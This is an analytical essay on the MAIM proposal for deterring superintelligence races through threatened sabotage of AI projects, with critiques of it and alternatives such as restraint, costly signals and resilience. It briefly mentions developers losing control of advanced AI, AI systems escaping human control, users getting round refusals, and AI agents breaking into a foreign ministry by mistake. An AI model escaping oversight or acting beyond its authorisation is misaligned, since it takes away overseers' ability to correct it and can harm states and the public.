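Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed MAIM in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states whether or not the rival could control it. A rival that kept control could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, the system itself might be dangerous. Other powers would therefore rather damage the project than wait.

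Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the world is already close to this situation, because AI projects are easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain that frontier development needs huge data centres, which are hard to bury because they give off so much heat. Most companies' security is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer that tried to fix all these weaknesses would fall behind its competitors. Spies and military hackers would prepare to attack such projects anyway, since preparing attacks is their job even when little is at stake.

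A state that felt threatened would escalate in steps, starting with spying and then secretly tampering with the rival's training runs. If that failed, it could openly hack the cooling systems or power stations that a data centre depends on. Missile strikes would come later, though Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think they would probably be unnecessary. As a last resort, the state could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step is also meant to warn the rival that worse will follow.

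Under one plan to make threatened sabotage less dangerous, states would tell one another which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. Developers would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and would avoid fortifying them in ways that looked like preparation for a bid for dominance. Governments could later add inspections and chips that report their own location. The plan resembles the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, and so agreed to stay vulnerable to each other.

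The idea of bombing data centres to prevent a disaster is older than MAIM. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international halt to frontier AI development. He wanted signatories to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. These strikes would enforce an agreement, whereas a state could start practising MAIM without one. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM's threats would lead to an agreement, because wary governments won't stop voluntarily unless they can catch and punish cheats.

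### A forecast or a recommendation?

MAIM can mean that states will sabotage one another's AI projects, or that they should be ready to. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, could not tell which of these Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang meant, so they tested only the forecast. They break it into four steps:

1. The first state with superintelligence could dominate the world.
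2. China would rather risk war than let the United States do that.
3. The United States would rather slow down than risk war with China.
4. Both countries therefore settle for limited AI development.

A reader defending MAIM in the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's essay argues that states can spy on and cripple any AI project that needs a vast number of chips in one place, and that they have reason to if a rival is about to pull far ahead or lose control of its AI. The reader recommends that states keep AI projects vulnerable in this way even when the technology no longer requires chips to be concentrated. For example, they might agree to keep their chips in a few places, or threaten to damage any large data centre that a rival tried to build underground.

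Someone could accept MAIM's forecast but reject its recommendation. An American official who expects China to sabotage American AI may want to make sabotage harder, which is the opposite of MAIM's recommendation. The forecast could also be only partly right, because states might sabotage one another without the threat of sabotage keeping anyone from racing. The simplest version of Root's game ends in mutual sabotage.

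The United States and China are not publicly known to have sabotaged each other's AI development. This could mean that the threat of sabotage is working, but it could equally mean that neither government believes the other is making a bid for dominance, or that neither has thought much about MAIM.

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt the first step. They thought China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal an American model. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of a few months could become enormous during an *intelligence recursion*, their term for AI research that runs without people. The reader who defended MAIM suggests that theft is a mild way to maim a project, since it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft does seem to reduce the danger of one state becoming dominant, but it would not reduce the danger of losing control of the AI, since two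 governments would then have the dangerous model instead of one.

According to Wildeford and Delaney, if the United States accepted MAIM, it would lock in today's balance of power and give up the chance to use AI to make the world more democratic. A president who slowed American companies because China had threatened them would also appear to have given in to blackmail.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

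The name MAIM deliberately echoes *mutual assured destruction* (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work and find that AI sabotage lacks, or may lack, each of them.

| Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI |
|---|---|
| A launch is an unmistakable line to cross | AI improves in small steps, with no obvious line |
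| Each side can see missiles coming | A developer could hide a project, or outsiders could misjudge it |
| The victim knows who attacked | The victim may never know |
| The victim can still strike back | Nobody knows whether it could |
| Retaliation would almost certainly be devastating | Sabotage might fail |
| Warheads do not launch themselves | Developers might lose control of advanced AI |
| Both sides understand the situation | Few officials think in terms of MAIM |

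Hendrycks and Khoja object that this judges MAIM by the wrong standard. MAD depends on retaliation after an attack, but under MAIM a state would damage a project before it succeeded, so it would not need forces that could survive a first strike. They add that the victim wouldn't need to know who was responsible, because a developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back, whoever the saboteur is.

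Anonymous sabotage makes retaliation less likely, but it fits badly with the rest of the plan. The early steps of the escalation ladder are supposed to warn a rival that it has gone too far, and a developer that blames a failed training run on a faulty chip has received no warning. A government that wants to send one has to make sure the victim knows who was responsible, which brings back the risk of retaliation.

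Mazarr makes a more basic objection, that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. In his view, peace held during the Cold War because neither side could carry out a successful first strike, whereas MAIM requires both sides to keep one ready. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems differ and instead compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. That comparison gives MAIM little support. The strikes of June 2025 delayed the programme only briefly and ended most inspections, while MAIM would need more inspection as tensions rose.

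### Seeing the danger in time

A state can't sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence unless it notices one. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that it might notice too late, or see a bid where there was none. (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, so he published this criticism of his own proposal.)

Arnold thinks MAIM relies too much on counting chips and data centres, when a better algorithm could matter just as much. DeepSeek's model of January 2025, which surprised senior American officials, needed far less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. Progress could also come too suddenly for anyone to confirm a report of it. Spies would have to watch many developers at once, including at least a dozen in the United States.

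Spying can make matters worse. An agent who can see how far a laboratory has got can usually steal its methods too, so the laboratory's government will treat him as a thief. That government also has a reason to spread false information understating its progress. If the rival state discovers the deception, it will suspect that it has missed other things too.

Arnold describes two mistakes American analysts might make. They might see China buying huge numbers of chips and conclude that it was racing to superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud-computing service. Or they might miss a new kind of model that was about to give China a decisive lead. A government that thinks missing such a model would be fatal will accept many more false alarms.

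Even a careful intelligence service would probably raise a false alarm eventually. Suppose it reviews the evidence every month and has a 2% chance each time of wrongly concluding that a rival is making a bid for dominance. Over five years, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 70%. MAIM is supposed to last for some years, until states can agree on something more stable, so officials would need to recognise a false alarm before acting on it.

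Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections and regular talks between rivals would make mistakes less likely. Their reply is partly convincing, because signs of a Chinese breakthrough would frighten Washington even without MAIM. But a government that had publicly promised to sabotage such a project, and whose hackers were already in the rival's networks, would find it harder to wait for better evidence. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller feared that the result would be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

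Arnold thinks MAIM could still work if governments tracked more signs of progress, including algorithms, data, energy and talent, and agreed in advance on what would justify acting. Each government could start collecting this information on its own, but agreeing on a threshold would be much harder.

### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and Khoja propose an intelligence recursion as the most important line not to cross. In their example, a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without human help, and rivals would clearly be justified in disrupting it. David Abecassis objects that such a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections this would take months or years. If those projections are wrong, states could use the same inspections to enforce an earlier line.

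Speed may be less of a problem than vagueness. Wildeford and Delaney compare gradual AI progress to slicing a salami, because no single slice is big enough to justify a war. Suppose AI does 60% of the research at an American company this year, 80% next year and 95% the year after. Chinese satellite images would show the same buildings throughout, and the company's own managers might disagree about whether people were still in charge.

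Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nobody knows how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a line can be too vague, and would not want a state to threaten sabotage over something as loosely defined as AGI.

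An intelligence recursion would be harder to identify than an attack on the power grid, the example Hendrycks and Khoja use. If hackers blacked out Chicago, everyone would know that something had happened, and the only doubt would be about how the United States would respond. But governments could disagree about whether an intelligence recursion had happened. Regular talks could reduce that disagreement, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, but only if companies let foreign officials learn how the companies do their research.

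### Sabotage that fails or leads to war

The American threat to answer a cyberattack with nuclear weapons also creates a problem for MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 version of the threat to argue that China might be too frightened to sabotage American AI. If the threat is strong enough to protect the power grid, as Hendrycks and Khoja think, it may also protect the data centres that use the grid. China's leaders might decide that risking an American superintelligence was less dangerous than risking a nuclear war.

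Sabotage may also fail, because a developer can rebuild or move its training elsewhere. Mazarr and his colleagues doubt that the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Causing only a short delay would require hitting far fewer targets.

Rehman and his co-authors also doubt that even a credible threat would deter anyone. A state that stops its programme to avoid sabotage loses roughly what it would lose if the sabotage took place. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 units to a state that builds it, sabotage has a 90% chance of stopping the state, and successful sabotage does 5 units of harm beyond the loss of the programme. Racing then has an expected value of 5.5 (10 − 4.5), while giving up is worth 0. The threat would deter this state only if the additional harm were greater than about 11.

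Hendrycks and Khoja respond that threats can be useful even against a state that keeps racing. The state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and it might choose less dangerous research methods to avoid provoking an attack. In the example, burdens like these could raise the extra harm above 11. They also think that a state which fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate would give its rivals ample proof of its hostile intentions.

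That last argument is the weakest part of their reply. A state might fortify its data centres because somebody had threatened to sabotage them. The Emirates began considering underground halls in 2026 after Iran had bombed data centres there, and nobody took this as a sign that the Emirates wanted to dominate the world. If American officials treated every Chinese bunker as proof of aggression, the threats made under MAIM would produce the evidence that seemed to justify them. Mazarr points out that the threat could also make a developer hurry, since a state that reached superintelligence before the attack might be able to prevent it.

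However, making AI projects invulnerable is also risky. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. On this view, Russia is a little less desperate if its hackers can reach a rival's data centre. How much less depends on whether the Kremlin believes in superintelligence, and its public statements give little sign that it does.

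### Self-defence or coercion?

Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the description better fits the state trying to dominate everyone else, and that damaging its project would be self-defence. They admit that few people yet see building superintelligence as an aggressive act, but they expect this to change, much as mutual assured destruction came to be taken seriously though it would have sounded absurd to most people in 1930.

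Threatening to damage a company's computers unless it stops its research is coercion in the ordinary sense of the word, even if there is a good reason for it. Whether it is justified is a separate question, which depends on whether the target really is bidding for dominance. Anthropic and OpenAI would say that they are developing products and curing diseases, and many of their employees would mean it. Most Americans would see a Chinese attack on these companies as an unprovoked attack on American business, and Congress would be under pressure to treat it as one.

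### Convincing a rival that it is safe

Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja never consider whether a state could earn some trust. Patell and Guest describe a strategy of restraint in which the United States would continue developing AI while showing other countries that it would not use the results to destroy their independence, even if it could.

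Patell and Guest present restraint as a benefit to the United States, which would avoid a very destructive war, and deny that it would be a favour to China. American planners sometimes made a similar choice during the Cold War, designing nuclear forces to keep the balance stable instead of to win a war. Patell and Guest don't claim restraint is the best strategy, only that it deserves comparison with the others.

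Restraint can also work without being completely convincing. A Chinese leader who doubts that AI can bring a decisive strategic advantage, or that the Americans are close to one, may need only modest reassurance to decide against war. The reassurance may also need to last only a limited time. If China expected to catch up within five years, it would need to feel safe only until then.

Any American promise faces two problems. The first, which Patell and Guest call the *power-shift problem*, is that a penalty that seems heavy today may mean little to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. The second, their *type-shift problem*, is that governments change their minds and presidents leave office. Even from a sincere promise, Beijing can learn only so much about how the next administration would act, or how the same people would behave once nobody could stop them.

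### What a promise has to cost

States often try to prove their intentions with *costly signals*, actions they would be reluctant to take if they were bluffing. Patell and Guest use a simple model to test which kinds could work here. In the model, the leading state is either restrained or aggressive. Its rival doesn't know which, and must decide whether to attack now or wait. If the rival waits, an aggressive leader will use its advantage unless something makes that not worth doing.

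Suppose, for illustration, that each side would lose 10 from an attack now. If the rival waits and the leader proves aggressive, the rival loses 100 and the leader gains 50. Without a signal, the rival should wait as long as it thinks the chance of an aggressive leader is below 10%.

A leader can *tie its hands* by accepting a penalty that applies only if it breaks its promise. The penalty has to be larger than everything an aggressive leader could gain by breaking the promise. If that gain were 50, a penalty of 20 would still leave the leader 30 ahead. With a penalty of 60, it would do better to keep its word, so the rival could safely wait.

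*Sunk costs*, which the leader pays at once and never recovers, do not prove that it is restrained. A restrained leader would spend up to 10 to avoid a war that would cost it 10. An aggressive one would spend up to 60, because it would avoid the same war and later gain 50. The aggressive leader would therefore pay more to look peaceful. *Instalment costs*, which the leader commits to paying later whatever it does, fail for the same reason.

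The model also illustrates the two problems. If AI raises the possible gain from 50 to 500, a penalty of 60 is far too small. And even with conclusive proof that today's leader is restrained, the rival might still expect a 15% chance of an aggressive successor, above the 10% it can accept. A large enough penalty would restrain the successor too, so binding a government is more useful than proving that its current leader is restrained.

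A strong promise may reveal very little about a leader's character, because an aggressive leader would also want to avoid an attack and would usually make the same promise as a restrained one. In Patell and Guest's model, only a restrained leader makes the promise if an aggressive one would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused. With the original numbers, that requires a penalty of at least 60 and an aggressive leader who expects to lose at least 10 by not exploiting its lead.

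The usual penalty for breaking an international promise is a damaged reputation. American voters may not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, particularly if the United States seems to benefit, and other states could do little to punish a country that dominated them. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because the United States would have to rule as a hated tyrant when it could have grown richer than everyone else instead. They doubt this would be enough to convince a rival that the United States would keep its promise.

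They have more hope for *reducible costs*, which a state incurs up front and recovers by behaving well. The United States could keep a large share of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them over the internet. If the United States attacked someone, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The chips would never have to be brought home, so the United States could not simply wait to get them back before breaking its word.

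Deciding how many chips were enough would be hard, and a state with superintelligence might be able to take them back by force. The host would also need to be safe from third parties. Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf showed how exposed American hardware abroad can be. Few companies would want to put tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips at similar risk, and no president is likely to propose such an arrangement soon.

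### Making an attack impossible

A state could try to make itself unable to carry out an attack, instead of penalising one. Patell and Guest call this a *foreclosure guarantee*. For instance, the United States might build AI systems that could not design new superweapons, or that would refuse to do so no matter who asked.

If a rival could be sure that such a guarantee would hold, it would have nothing to fear from a change of president. But there are at least four obstacles:

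- **Control.** Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably, and users often find ways round the restrictions.
- **Verification.** A rival would have to check every powerful system it knew about and also be sure that there were no secret ones. Anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its training to refuse.
- **Useful inventions.** An AI system that does only peaceful research might still discover something that the armed forces could use.
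- **Successors.** A system that would never help with an attack might help build another system that would.

Solving the last of these problems could create a new danger. Each AI system would have to pass its limits on to the next in a way that people could not easily undo. Safety researchers usually want people to be able to change AI systems easily, since developers may need to correct one whose goals turn out to be wrong.

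Some guarantees would apply to weapons. Patell and Guest discuss the engineer Eric Drexler's idea of *active shields*, weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. These would have to make up a large part of the arsenal, or a rival would worry about the rest. The owner might also fake an attack to unlock them, and an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. A weapon that cannot work inside another country's borders would be easier to trust, because it only has to detect its own location.

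A state could also arrange for its own assets to shut down if it struck first, for example by fitting its military data centres with a switch that cut their power, although the switch would be an obvious target for enemy hackers. The closest precedent for such an automatic penalty is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Any party could report a serious breach, and United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result, which shows that governments can dispute even an automatic penalty.

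### Steps that Washington could take now

Patell and Guest also list less drastic measures. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their *model specifications*, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. The president could appoint people with a record of caution about using force, and the Pentagon could tell more members of Congress about secret weapons developed with AI.

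Congress could also demand a say before any first strike. Patell and Guest note that the wording of such a requirement would matter. A 2014 war powers bill, which never became law, covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI-controlled weapons might involve no soldiers and end within hours. The requirement would also have to cover secret operations, because the president can sometimes limit notice of these to eight members of Congress.

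Each of these measures would be weak by itself. A law would probably reassure Beijing more than an appointment or a speech, since the next president could not cancel it alone. Some measures could backfire. For example, new rules for AI-derived weapons might convince Chinese analysts that the United States already had such weapons. Restraint seems most useful while governments are still unsure how much AI will change the balance of power. If China became certain that the United States was a year away from superintelligence, a rule about congressional briefings would probably make little difference.

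### Living with a rival's progress

Mazarr's plan, *Resilient Equilibrium*, combines restraint with protection. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would also watch Chinese progress closely, avoid falling far behind and make its society harder to hurt. It would spread out and protect its data centres, improve cybersecurity and prepare essential services to keep running during an attack.

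Mazarr's plan and MAIM take opposite approaches to protecting data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid drastic fortification because mutual vulnerability makes a bid for dominance too risky. Mazarr wants data centres protected because states are less tempted to launch an attack that would achieve little. He also wants both countries to be able to retaliate after an attack, as in the Cold War.

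The disagreement is largely about how superintelligence will arrive. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others. If so, no country would suddenly find itself helpless, and the more pressing dangers would be terrorists using AI to make a pathogen or AI systems escaping human control, which the United States and China could not prevent by bombing each other.

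If Mazarr is wrong and progress comes in a sudden leap, a state might break its promise not to attack after the first alarming intelligence report. MAIM is meant for that situation, but spies would find a sudden leap hardest to detect in time. Slow progress would give MAIM's inspectors and negotiators time to work, though it would also make sabotage less necessary. Mazarr's plan therefore looks better if progress is gradual, and neither plan looks reliable if it is sudden.

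Like Mazarr's plan, RAND's Rideout strategy, by Frelinger and Mueller, relies on resilience. It is inspired by the changes that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War, and aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI while leaving American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards. Unlike MAIM, it doesn't require anyone to identify when a rival becomes dangerous. The United States could also begin without China's agreement, since better-protected networks and power supplies would be worth having even if AGI never arrived.

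However, Rideout would do little to stop either country from building a system that nobody could control, whereas MAIM is at least meant to discourage the most reckless research. A government worried mainly about China would probably find Rideout safer, but one worried mainly about superintelligence would want limits on development in both countries.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI. Such contacts would help all of these strategies. Under MAIM, the two governments need to explain what they would regard as a bid for dominance. If they rely on restraint instead, they need a forum where they can negotiate promises and find out whether the other side believes them.

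Patell and Guest think that regular diplomacy can help a little with the type-shift problem, because each meeting gives a rival new evidence about what the other government wants. They also warn that private assurances are easy to give, so an aggressive government would offer them too. Dialogue can't limit what either country builds unless it leads to an agreement that each side can check.

The talks have not stopped the two governments from using trade restrictions against each other's AI industries, as the American rule on rented chips showed in November.

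The incident channel could be useful even if relations stay this poor. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese ministry by mistake, Washington could tell Beijing within hours instead of leaving it to discover the intrusion and guess why it happened.
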